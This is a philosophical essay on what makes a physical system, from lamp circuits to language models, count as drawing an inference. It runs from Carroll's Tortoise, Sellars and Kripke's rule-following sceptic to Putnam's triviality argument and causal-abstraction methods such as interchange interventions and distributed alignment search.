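The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept the missing statement and writes it down as C. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. He says he would first have to accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, so Achilles writes that down as D. When the narrator returns months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and says there are several million more to come.

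The lamp box has the same problem if its owners try to represent everything. Suppose they worry that the box lights its lamp without "accepting" that the premises support the conclusion, so they add a wire C and set it high when they accept "if both premises are true, so is the conclusion". The lamp now has to light when all three wires are high, which takes a three-input gate. If the old gate needed a wire to represent what it did, so does the new one. However many wires they add, the lamp lights only because a gate that no wire represents passes current.

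At some point, then, a reasoner has to go from premises to conclusion without first accepting another statement that the step is allowed. Logicians list rules of inference separately from axioms because nobody can derive anything new from axioms without a rule. The basic step therefore seems to exercise a disposition to pass from statements of one form to a statement of another. On this view, the Tortoise has all the premises he needs and lacks only this disposition.

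Carroll did not draw this conclusion himself, and it makes a person seem somewhat like the lamp box, since a gate also has a disposition. The regress shows that some step is not a further belief of the same kind as the premises, but not that every disposition to take that step would make it an inference.

### Sellars on rules and material inference

Sellars faced a similar regress about language in the 1950s. If learning to speak meant learning to obey the rules of a language, a child would have to understand the rules before she could speak. She would need another language for that, with its own rules to learn.

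Sellars's solution was what he called pattern-governed behaviour. Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes his 1974 account, in which behaviour fits a pattern because training has strengthened the tendency to produce it and weakened competing tendencies. The speaker need not intend the pattern. For example, parents smile when their toddler says "red" on seeing a tomato and correct her if she says it about lettuce, and in time her speech fits a rule that she couldn't state.

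A child's parents can state the rule she is learning, or at least can tell when she breaks it. Sellars distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how something ought to be. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour. The clock cannot obey that rule, but the rule gives its owner a reason to have it repaired. Similarly, a child who accepts "all whales are mammals" and "all mammals are animals" ought to be ready to accept "all whales are animals". At first, her teacher acts on this rule. Later, the child can use it to criticise other people's reasoning and her own, whereas a calculator never comes to do the kind of testing that engineers do on it.

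This account avoids the regress for each learner but leaves open where the first teachers came from. Natural selection can explain part of this, because it shapes patterns of behavior without a teacher, as in Sellars's example of honeybee dances. It is less clear how groups of animals with such patterns came to correct each other by rules. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which builds on Sellars and the philosopher John Haugeland, treats rule-following as a natural part of human life that has a social side and requires resilience.

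Sellars also thought that some good inferences do not depend on logical form. In "Inference and Meaning" (1953), he held that the step from rain to wet streets can be a correct inference without being short for an argument with the extra premise that rain always wets the streets. On his view, the step can follow a *material* rule of inference, which depends on words such as "rain" and "wet" and not only on words such as "all" and "if".

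Sellars based his case for such rules on statements about what would have happened, such as "if it had rained, the streets would be wet." This conditional goes beyond describing past showers, and a pattern in actual cases may not hold in hypothetical ones. If everyone on a certain bus happens to be over forty, it doesn't follow that a particular schoolgirl would be over forty if she were on the bus. Sellars thought the conditional about rain expresses a rule of inference, and that accepting such rules is part of knowing what "rain" means.

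If he was right, the depressive's step could still be an inference despite lacking a logical form, since the step from rain to wet streets lacks one too. Material inference also makes the task harder for an observer who has only physical data. She could discover Barbara, as a rule about which words to copy, by watching the student's hand over many syllogisms. But no rule about shapes connects "rain" with "wet", so she would find only that one mark tends to follow the other. An observer of the depressive would find the same.

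Philosophers also disagree about whether meaning or inference comes first. Sellars held that the proper inferences help fix what words mean, so an investigator would have to work out the two together. Boghossian once held a similar view about logical words but came to think it confused. He argued that people reason with the contents of thoughts rather than with bare symbols, so the meaning of "if" explains how we reason with it, not the other way round. An investigator who accepted this would have to know what a system's states mean before she could say what it infers.

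### Addition, quaddition and a bent Barbara

If the basic step in reasoning is a disposition, it matters whether dispositions can determine which rule someone follows. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that they cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the book as the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules.

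Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, summarises the problem. Suppose someone has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A "bizarre" sceptic replies that if she means the same by "+" as she always has, she should answer 5. Perhaps she has always meant *quus*, which Kripke defined like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

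All her earlier answers fit both functions. The sceptic challenges her to name a fact about herself that makes it true that she meant plus.

She might answer that she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic then says that by "count" she meant "quount", which means counting in the usual way unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She has to apply any instructions she quotes, and the sceptic can raise the same doubt about how to apply them. Kripke's argument resembles Carroll's here, because writing down another rule doesn't settle how to use the rules already written.

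We can do the same for Barbara. Suppose no one has ever drawn a conclusion by Barbara from a pair of premises totaling more than 4,000 letters. Bent Barbara is the rule that takes "all S are M" and "all M are P" to "all S are P" if the premises total at most 4,000 letters, and to "all P are S" if they total more. Every conclusion that anyone has ever drawn by Barbara also fits bent Barbara. What makes it true that a student reasoning about whales is following Barbara rather than bent Barbara?

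Pointing out that bent Barbara is invalid doesn't answer the sceptic, because people do follow invalid rules, and the sceptic is asking which rule the reasoner follows, not which one she should follow. Pointing out that Barbara is simpler doesn't help either. Simplicity can be a reason to prefer one hypothesis about the facts to another, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which rule she follows.

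This makes the argument relevant to the determination claim as well as the recognition claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* makes the related point that the sceptic thinks a person has no dispositions in cases beyond her reach, not that nobody knows what they are. Kripke's sceptic also lets her appeal to any mental fact, including facts that no physical description would mention. If his argument succeeds, dualists can't explain which rule she follows either.

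### Whether dispositions can answer Kripke

Kripke rejects the obvious reply that she means plus because she is disposed to give sums. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, thought this rejection more important and more controversial than Kripke's rejection of answers based on past use or inner experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* divides Kripke's case against the reply into three problems: dispositions are finite, they include systematic errors, and meaning is normative.

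Finitude is a problem for the view that a person's dispositions determine which rule she follows. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The same is true of syllogisms with terms a billion letters long. Defenders of the dispositional view can appeal to what she would say with unlimited time and memory, much as physicists describe gases as if their molecules had no size. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with an enormously enlarged brain would say, and that she might go mad. If we stipulate that she would still follow the same rule, we assume what the dispositions were meant to explain.

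A better reply breaks the task into small steps. A column of two digits has ten possible digits above, ten below, and a carry of 0 or 1, so a schoolchild can practise all 200 cases. If she also moves one column to the left each time, those 200 dispositions yield an answer to a sum of any length. If she were instead disposed to stop moving left at the fifty-seventh column, as a sceptic might suggest, something in her would have to keep track of the columns, and an investigator could look for it. Likewise, following bent Barbara requires something that responds to the length of the premises. If the student's brain contains nothing of the kind, bent Barbara isn't the rule that produces her conclusions.

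This seems to me the most promising answer, but it rules out only rivals that need extra machinery. A calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error message for 99,999,999 + 1. Its circuits fit "add, and break down when the display is full" as well as they fit "add up to 99,999,999, and show an error message after that". Nothing inside the calculator determines whether the error message is part of its rule or a limit on its ability to follow the rule.

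Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, goes further and concludes that no physical features of a computer can determine whether it adds or "quadds". He points out that however many outputs we have seen, the next one might be 5. That is true if we have only the outputs to go on, but a circuit diagram can rule out many future outputs that a list of past ones leaves possible.

Kripke's point about errors is harder to answer. Suppose a boy always forgets to carry and gives 115 as the sum of 68 and 57. If he means whatever function fits his dispositions, he means one for which 115 is correct, and he never makes a mistake. A defender of this view can count only the answers he would give in good conditions, when he is sober and paying attention. But defining good conditions as those in which he adds correctly would be circular, and some people make the same mistake even when they are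 sober and paying attention.

Looking at what happens afterwards is more promising. The boy would probably take back 115 if someone went through the columns with him, and this is also one of his dispositions. However, a confident bully could also talk him out of a right answer, so we would have to say which changes of mind count as corrections.

Machines raise the same difficulty. If a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, its owner will say it has malfunctioned. Feser relates Kripke's reply that an output counts as a malfunction only relative to the program the machine is running, and that program is what we were trying to identify. Functionalism is the view that mental states are whatever states play the right causal roles. Berger (2012) presents Kripke's argument as a refutation of this view, because every physical machine realises its abstract program imperfectly. Kripke gave the argument in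 a 1984 lecture, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) discusses it and some questions it leaves unresolved.

The calculator's history is the obvious source of a standard. Its engineers wanted a machine that adds, so an answer of 5 is a fault. A reasoner's teachers, or natural selection, might provide a standard in the same way. But no teacher has marked a syllogism of more than 4,000 letters, so the teachers' corrections alone do not favour Barbara over bent Barbara. Saying that training shaped a mechanism, not just a list of answers, helps, but it raises again the question of how the mechanism should behave when it reaches its limits.

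His remaining objection is that dispositions concern what a person *will* say, whereas meaning plus by "+" settles what she *ought* to say. Some philosophers reply that this "ought" is weak. If "+" means plus, 125 is correct and 5 is incorrect, but calling an answer correct doesn't oblige anyone to give it. Someone who says 5 as a joke hasn't broken a duty. On this reply, dispositions only have to settle which function she means, which leaves the problems of finitude and error. Sellars could also answer that "ought" isn't a descriptive word, so its absence from a physical description doesn't mean that a fact is missing.

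In his own solution, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. On this view, we say someone means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough, and saying so is useful because it tells us whom to trust with sums. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask which rule a calculator or a brain, considered by itself, follows.

### Boghossian's taking condition

Boghossian granted, for the sake of argument, that there is a fact about which rule a person has adopted, and asked how the rule could guide her. He proposed the *taking condition*, which says that a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. He adapted it from the logician Gottlob Frege, but unlike Frege's version, it allows bad inferences from false premises.

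The depressive fails the condition, since he doesn't take his fun to support anything about suffering. Boghossian thinks the condition also explains why a scientist may not mind, but a mathematician should, when a critic points out that an argument's premises make its conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. The two differ in how they took their premises to support their conclusions. Someone might also claim to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, without knowing a proof. The theorem does follow from the axioms, but this hardly seems to be an inference. Boghossian's explanation is that no ordinary person could see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the steps in between.

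Taking is hard to define. It can't always be a belief about one's own premises and conclusions, because children reason without the concepts of premise and conclusion. In one of Boghossian's examples, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree and reasons that his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree, so the friend must be behind the hedge. Taking also can't be a belief that the conclusion is true if the premises are, if that belief works as another premise, because that starts Carroll's regress.

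Boghossian objects to the idea that taking premises to support a conclusion consists in what the person would say if asked for her reasons. Her reply might be good evidence of why she believed the conclusion, but it can't make it true that her premises led her to believe it, because that had either happened or not before anyone asked.

Boghossian was more attracted to the idea that taking consists in following a rule, but this leads to a regress of its own. To follow the rule about email, a person seems to have to know what the rule requires, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that she should answer it, which is itself an inference. If every inference involves following a rule and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody could ever begin to infer anything. Explaining rule-following in terms of dispositions would stop the regress, but Boghossian thinks this leaves out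 taking altogether. In 2012 he concluded that rule-following probably can't be analysed, and that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a naturalistic view of the world as consciousness is.

That conclusion supports the definability claim more than the determination claim, because the physical facts may still determine where a notion applies even if nobody can analyse the notion.

By 2018 Boghossian thought he could answer the regresses. A person doesn't need an inference to enter the state of taking, because it can just strike her that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Nor does she need one to act on that state. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left doesn't stop to reason before each stroke. The example shows that a general intention can control particular actions without inference. But the intention presumably works because practice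 has given her the right dispositions, and Boghossian had found dispositions inadequate. He also admits that people notice no state of taking in quick, everyday inferences. He says it is there tacitly, but a tacit state is difficult to distinguish from a mere readiness to draw the conclusion.

Other philosophers have dropped the condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that processes below the level of the person can't satisfy it, but takes this as a reason to reject the condition. He compares inference with acting for a reason. A man can take an umbrella because it is raining without judging that the rain supports doing so. Broome (2012) sets the condition aside because it fits practical reasoning badly, and prefers to explain reasoning as following a rule. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that takings can't account for all the knowledge people gain by inference,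 and that we can understand inference without them.

Giving up the condition doesn't automatically mean that machines infer. In an earlier draft, Smithies discussed a machine, described by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose states cause one another in a way that mirrors valid arguments. Smithies wrote that, intuitively, someone could build this machine without building a rational thinker.

Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, replaces the condition with a different test. An account of inference should explain why a person can't sensibly draw a conclusion while judging the step to be bad. Something is wrong with saying "it rained, so the streets are wet, but that's a bad inference", much as something is wrong with saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it". This conflict can't arise for dominoes, because they can't judge their own steps.

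Hilary Kornblith has a looser standard for reasoning. He contrasts a frog with a piping plover, a shorebird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. The frog snaps at a lead pellet as if it were a fly, and does so again whenever another rolls past. The plover stops pretending for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Kornblith calls this reasoning because the bird's states interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian objects that the depressive's thoughts also interact this way. Kornblith could reply that the plover's behaviour changes when it learns something relevant, whereas the depressive would probably keep having his gloomy thought whatever he learned.

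### What evidence each account requires

Inferring takes more than conforming to a rule, so a record of outputs is not enough to identify it. The dominoes conform to a rule, and so does a parrot that has memorised the right replies, but neither infers that the streets are wet. Even a record of every syllogism a student has ever drawn would fit bent Barbara as well as Barbara, so it cannot show which rule the student followed.

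Accounts based on dispositions require evidence about causes. An investigator would need to know whether both premises contribute to the conclusion, whether the conclusion changes when the terms change, and whether anything responds to irrelevant features such as length. Formal tests exist for this kind of structure. The lamp box does well on the first question, since each wire makes a difference, but it has no parts that correspond to "whales" or "mammals". The investigator would also need a system's history to show that someone built or trained it to conform.

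For Sellars, and for anyone who answers Kripke by appealing to correction, it matters whether a system withdraws a conclusion when someone points out the fallacy, and whether it avoids the same fallacy next time with different terms. Correction alone is weak evidence, since some memory chips detect and reverse their own errors and nobody takes that for reasoning. It would be stronger evidence if a system gave up bad conclusions when it received good objections and kept sound ones when it received bad objections. But to run that test, the investigator has to know which objections are good.

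Boghossian's account requires evidence of a further state, a taking. Removing a component can show that it connects premises to conclusion, but not that it is a taking. A person who lost such a component would be in the Tortoise's position, accepting both premises without drawing the conclusion. Similarly, if an engineer removes the gate from the lamp box, both wires can be high while the lamp stays dark, but the missing component is only a gate. To call a component a taking, an investigator would also have to show that it represents the premises as *supporting* the conclusion, which she cannot do by measurement until she has some way of assigning meanings to physical states.

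## Testing whether a system implements an inference rule without using semantic words

It is hard to measure whether a system takes its premises to support a conclusion. It may be easier to find out whether the system carries out a rule such as Barbara, whatever its states mean. An investigator can write the lamp box's rule without semantic words, as a computation with two inputs, X1 and X2, each either 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. She still needs a definition of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out.

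On the simplest definition, a system implements a computation if someone can match its physical states with the computation's states so that the two change in corresponding ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites a 1967 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam as an early example of this definition. Putnam later gave the best-known argument against it.

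### Putnam's proof and Searle's wall

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table that specifies which state follows each one. A system is open if outside influences such as light and gravity reach it.

Consider a stone on a garden wall and an automaton that loops through three states. In state P it has one premise, in Q it has both, and in R it has drawn the conclusion. Sunlight, heat and the pull of the moon keep changing, so the stone is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. Let s1 to s6 be its conditions in six successive hours, and define the automaton's states like this:

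- P = s1 or s4
- Q = s2 or s5
- R = s3 or s6

Over the six hours the stone goes through P, Q, R, P, Q, R, as the table requires. Physical laws and the stone's surroundings take it from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3, so the sequence isn't a coincidence. An observer who groups the hours differently can make the same stone implement another automaton, and one who divides the day into shorter intervals can get a run of any length.

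That part of the proof covers automata without inputs or outputs. For automata that have them, Putnam argued that a system implements every automaton whose outward behaviour it shares. The lamp box would then implement every possible way of working out when to light its lamp.

John Searle similarly argued in 1992 that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. His reason was that some pattern in the movement of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that observers assign computation to things, and that it is not a physical feature of them.

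Another possible conclusion is that the simple definition doesn't support the determination claim. Under that definition, the physical facts do settle which syllogisms the stone implements, because it implements all of them. But the definition doesn't distinguish a reasoner from a stone, which is a good reason to look for a stricter one.

### Chalmers's repair

In his 1996 paper "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?", David Chalmers required a system to make the right transitions in circumstances that did not occur as well as in those that did. Whenever the system is in a state that counts as P, however it got there, it must go on to a state that counts as Q. The stone fails this test because the observer's definitions cover only what it did that day. If a cloud had covered the sun at ten o'clock, the stone would have entered a condition that is not on her list. The lamp box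 passes because the lamp would have stayed dark if wire B had been low.

Chalmers noticed that this requirement alone is still too weak. Suppose an alarm clock has a volume knob. The hands advance whatever else happens, and the knob stays where it is until someone turns it. For any automaton that takes no input, an observer can match each starting state with a different knob setting. She can then match the clock's successive states at that setting with the automaton's run from that starting state. Every state of the automaton then has a physical counterpart that would reliably lead to the right successor, so by this requirement the clock implements every such automaton.

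He answered by requiring more structure. In what he called a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to a separate part of the system. The parts must also affect one another as the table specifies. An automaton with 20 components that are each 0 or 1 has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combined states, and the system must make the right transition from every one. A stone is very unlikely to have 20 parts that do this.

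Some philosophers doubt that even this is enough. They argue that an observer can also match the full set of hypothetical transitions if she can divide up the system's states however she likes and join them with "or", a reply that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) traces to Putnam. The dispute therefore depends on which ways of defining states are allowed.

### One cause for many transitions

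Chalmers's condition also does not distinguish a system that uses a rule from one that uses a list of answers. Gareth Evans illustrated this difference in 1981 with an imaginary language of ten names and ten predicates, which yield 100 sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence. Another has an entry for each of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so we can't tell from a speaker's answers which one she tacitly knows. Evans thought there is still a fact about which one she knows. If she knows the second theory, a single state of hers helps explain her understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name.

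Martin Davies and Christopher Peacocke developed this idea in the 1980s. In Davies's version, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the transitions the rule covers have a common causal explanation.

Suppose two boxes use the syllogism Barbara to draw conclusions about ten terms. The first has a table with a row for each of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 pairs of premises with three different terms. The second copies the subject of one premise and the predicate of the other into the conclusion. Both give the same answers, but one broken row spoils a single conclusion in the first box, whereas a broken copying part spoils all 720 in the second. Adding an eleventh term requires 270 new rows in the first box, but only a way to take in the new word in the second.

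Not every shared cause is a "common causal explanation" of the box's answers. The 720 rows share a power supply, which explains why the box gives an answer but not why its answers about whales begin with "whales". In the first box, those answers begin that way because of 72 separate rows, while in the second they do because of a single part.

An investigator can apply this test without semantic words, because the rule concerns which marks the box copies. But she needs a more exact way to say that part of the box does what the rule describes.

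### Causal abstraction

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable's value from the values of others. To intervene on a variable is to hold it at a chosen value regardless of its mechanism. Let L be a detailed model, such as one of the lamp box's voltages, and let H be a simple model, such as the computation with X1 and X2. The investigator needs a function τ that turns states of L into states of H, and a function ω that turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

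τ(the result of running L under i) = the result of running H under ω(i)

She can therefore get the same answer by intervening on the detailed model, running it and translating the result, or by translating the intervention first and then running the simple model.

For the lamp box, let τ turn any voltage above 3 into 1 and any voltage below 1 into 0. Suppose wire B is at 0 volts and she clamps wire A at 5. The lamp stays dark, which translates to 0. In the simple model, setting X1 to 1 while X2 is 0 also gives 0. The results match in the other cases too, so the box passes. Each variable in H has a separate set of variables in L, which makes this a *constructive* abstraction.

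Geiger and colleagues propose that implementation is causal abstraction of this kind, except that the investigator may re-describe the low-level variables by any one-to-one function from a permitted class before grouping them. They intend this as a more precise form of Chalmers's idea that an implementation mirrors the causal structure of the computation.

Researchers cannot try every intervention on a large neural network, so they usually make interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. They then rerun the base, replacing the part of the internal state that supposedly holds a variable with its state from the source run. If the network implements the proposed algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output when that variable takes its source value and everything else comes from the base. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey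 of such methods, uses swaps of this kind to test whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour and removes components to test whether they are necessary.

The procedure involves numbers, functions and interventions, so it contains no semantic words. But the researcher has to supply the algorithm or the proposed match, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out. Meehl's physiologist likewise had to describe what the movement achieved before he could see that the clerk's neurons were organised.

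### Two premises spread over two units

Suppose an engineer rebuilds the lamp box so that no wire holds a single premise. Two units now hold the sum and the difference of the inputs, each divided by the square root of 2:

h1 = (X1 + X2)/1.414

h2 = (X1 − X2)/1.414

The lamp lights when h1 is greater than 1. This happens only when both inputs are 1, so the new box lights the lamp for the same inputs as the old one.

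An investigator suspects that the box stores X1 and X2 separately and then combines them. She uses (0,1) as the base, with only the second premise accepted, and (1,0) as the source, with only the first accepted. The lamp is dark in both runs. If she could replace the base's X1 with the source's, the inputs would effectively be (1,1), and the lamp should light under the rule.

| State of the box | h1 | h2 | Inputs it corresponds to | Output |
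|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.707 | −0.707 | (0,1) | 0 |
| Source | 0.707 | 0.707 | (1,0) | 0 |
| Base with the source's h1 | 0.707 | −0.707 | (0,1) | 0 |
| Base with the source's h2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | (1,0) | 0 |
| Base with the source's X1 direction | 1.414 | 0 | (1,1) | 1 |

Replacing h1 changes nothing, because h1 is the same in both runs. Replacing h2 turns the base run into the source run, and the lamp stays dark. If she tested only single units, she would conclude that the box doesn't store X1 anywhere.

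But (h1 + h2)/1.414 equals X1, and (h1 − h2)/1.414 equals X2. On a graph with h1 and h2 as its axes, each input has its own direction, at 45 degrees to the axes. So she converts both states to these coordinates, which gives (0,1) for the base and (1,0) for the source. She replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1,1), and converts the result back to h1 = 1.414 and h2 = 0. The lamp lights, as the rule predicts. The alignment map is the function that converts the units' values into coordinates for the algorithm's variables.

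There are four possible bases and four possible sources, so she can test 16 pairs. Replacing the X1 direction gives the predicted output in all 16. Replacing h1 alone or h2 alone gives it in 12, which is no better than a lamp that never lights, because the rule predicts a 1 in only four pairs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method that goes beyond a single score and sorts inputs by whether the proposed abstraction holds for them.

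More than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same system. The rebuilt box also fits an algorithm that counts the premises its owners accept and lights the lamp when the count is two. Under that algorithm, h1 stands for the count, and replacing it gives the predicted output in all 16 pairs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the related point that the usual score uses only the algorithm's output under the intervention and ignores its variables and mechanisms.

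### How researchers learn an alignment map

With two units, the investigator could find the 45-degree rotation by hand. A real layer may have thousands of units, so researchers have a program search for the map. One method, called distributed alignment search, goes like this:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of new coordinates that will stand for each variable.
2. The program starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's state.
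3. It picks a base and a source, rotates both states, moves the chosen variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back.
4. The network finishes its run from the altered state.
5. The program compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay the same.
6. After many repetitions, the researcher tries the map on new pairs and counts how often the output is right. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

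Researchers have tried such a test with a task from research on animal minds. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not succeeded. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of units in a trained network that represented those two results, but the algorithm fitted when they allowed a rotation of the units' activations.

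The search checks only whether the outputs are correct, not what the map computes internally. This is harmless if the map can only perform rotations, but a more flexible map might compute part of the algorithm itself.

### The proof that any network matches any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five assumptions, that if the map can be any function that is one-to-one within each layer, then any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task under every interchange intervention. This is a triviality result like Putnam's, but it applies to a much stricter definition of implementation.

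- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sentences are countable.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network is large and deep enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
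- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues defend these as reasonable. For example, they prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second one if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof uses the fact that there are more real numbers than inputs. In a given layer, each input produces a different state, so the mathematician can choose a map that gives no two inputs the same number in any new coordinate. Any single coordinate is therefore enough to identify the input, and so to determine the value of every variable in any algorithm. She can let the first coordinate stand for X1 and the second for X2, or use them for the variables of a different algorithm.

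The next step, the swap, moves one coordinate from the source to the base. This creates a mixture in which that coordinate identifies one input and the rest identify another. No input produces such a mixture in ordinary running, so she can still choose which network state it corresponds to. She works out what the algorithm would output after the swap and picks a state that makes the network give that output. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Slight changes to that state leave the output the same, so uncountably many states would work, and there are only countably many mixtures. She can therefore give each mixture its own state, which keeps the map one-to-one. She repeats this layer by layer, using the spare units to carry the earlier variables forward.

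The map has been made to fit the predictions, much as Putnam's observer defined P, Q and R only after seeing what the stone did. But the new result also covers swaps that put the network into states it would never otherwise reach, so requiring the right behaviour in hypothetical circumstances does not rule out such a map.

The theorem applies only if the algorithm gives the same outputs as the network when nobody intervenes, so it does not show that a network for one task also performs another. It also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a single coordinate could identify every sentence in an experiment but not every possible sentence. The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it.

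### Maps for networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps and compared three kinds. The simplest left the units as they were, the second could rotate a layer, and the third was a neural network that could run backwards as well as forwards.

Their first experiments used the task with two pairs of objects and a small network with three layers of 16 units. The network was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With rotations, the algorithm that makes both comparisons fitted the early layers much better than the third, as earlier researchers had found. With the most flexible maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly. A conclusion that the network makes its comparisons early on would therefore depend on using rotations. Even when the network's weights were random, a flexible map reached more than 80 per cent.

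Every kind of map failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the answer from the copy and the other three objects. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, about what guessing would give. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist if the network meets the assumptions, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they had not found one. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps got more than 99 per cent of those same swaps right, but with the usual 1,280,000, accuracy did not exceed 55 per cent. They concluded that their maps were probably too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

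The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The task was to complete sentences about two people. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was introduced first or second, then picks the other name.

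Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), learned the task. Sutter and colleagues could still match the algorithm to the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had failed to learn it. Before training, when their weights were random, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly, and the two smaller ones matched it less well after training. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage, including the start. When the maps were rotations, the fit tracked the model's progress more closely.

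These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They are possible because the score counts only runs in which the researcher makes a swap, and every swap passes through the map. A flexible enough map can learn to recognise the sentence pattern and push the network towards the right name. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns more generally that an effect may reflect how researchers intervened, and a model with random weights is a very clear case of this.

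Another experiment distinguished the trained models from the random ones. In the main tests, the same names could appear in the sentences used to train the map and those used to test it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map for the random model failed. For the trained model with 410 million parameters, the flexible map remained perfect and a rotation did reasonably well.

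### Whether limits on the map are principled

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They hold that the network implements the algorithm if a suitable map exists, however contorted the map is. Their reason is that an explanation of this kind is supposed to show how to control a system and what would happen if things were different, and the map shows both. They add that many true claims of implementation explain very little.

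Geiger and colleagues give an example of two circuits for the task with pairs. The first compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, B1 and B2. The second also computes B1, but it computes the final answer, D, directly from all four objects and outputs a copy of D. B1 doesn't affect the second circuit's output, but B2 is 1 exactly when B1 and D are equal, so a one-to-one translation turns the second circuit into the first. To "set B1 to 1" in the translated sense, an engineer has to fix B1 and also rewire D so that it depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues admit that people may feel strongly that the second circuit doesn't implement the first one's algorithm, but they think this feeling is really about which explanations are good.

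This position is consistent, but it moves the problem to judging which explanations are good. Someone who asks whether a machine draws a syllogism wants an answer that doesn't apply to every sufficiently large network with the same outputs. On this account, only that judgement could provide one, and Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations depend on the goals and background knowledge of the people who receive them. Whether a machine reasons would then depend partly on who is asking, unless something about the machine itself favours some maps over others.

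One candidate is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. This restriction has a physical basis, since a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can pick out anything stored along a straight direction in a single step. It also gives sensible results in the simple cases, permitting the 45-degree rotation in the rebuilt lamp box and ruling out the nonlinear translation between the two circuits. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses only linear maps, partly because Sutter and colleagues showed that a successful match supports weaker conclusions when the maps are more flexible.

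However, a network need not store information this way. Some small networks that repeat sequences of symbols record each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activation. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but this covers only the models studied so far. Even linear maps may add information of their own. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got higher scores with them than the network itself achieved on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of it.

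*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) assumes that a researcher has already divided a network's coordinates into blocks, one for each concept. It proves which re-codings preserve every constructive abstraction that anyone could build on those blocks. A researcher may re-code each block internally in any one-to-one way, and may also move coordinates to new positions while keeping track of which coordinates belong together. Any other re-coding breaks at least one abstraction.

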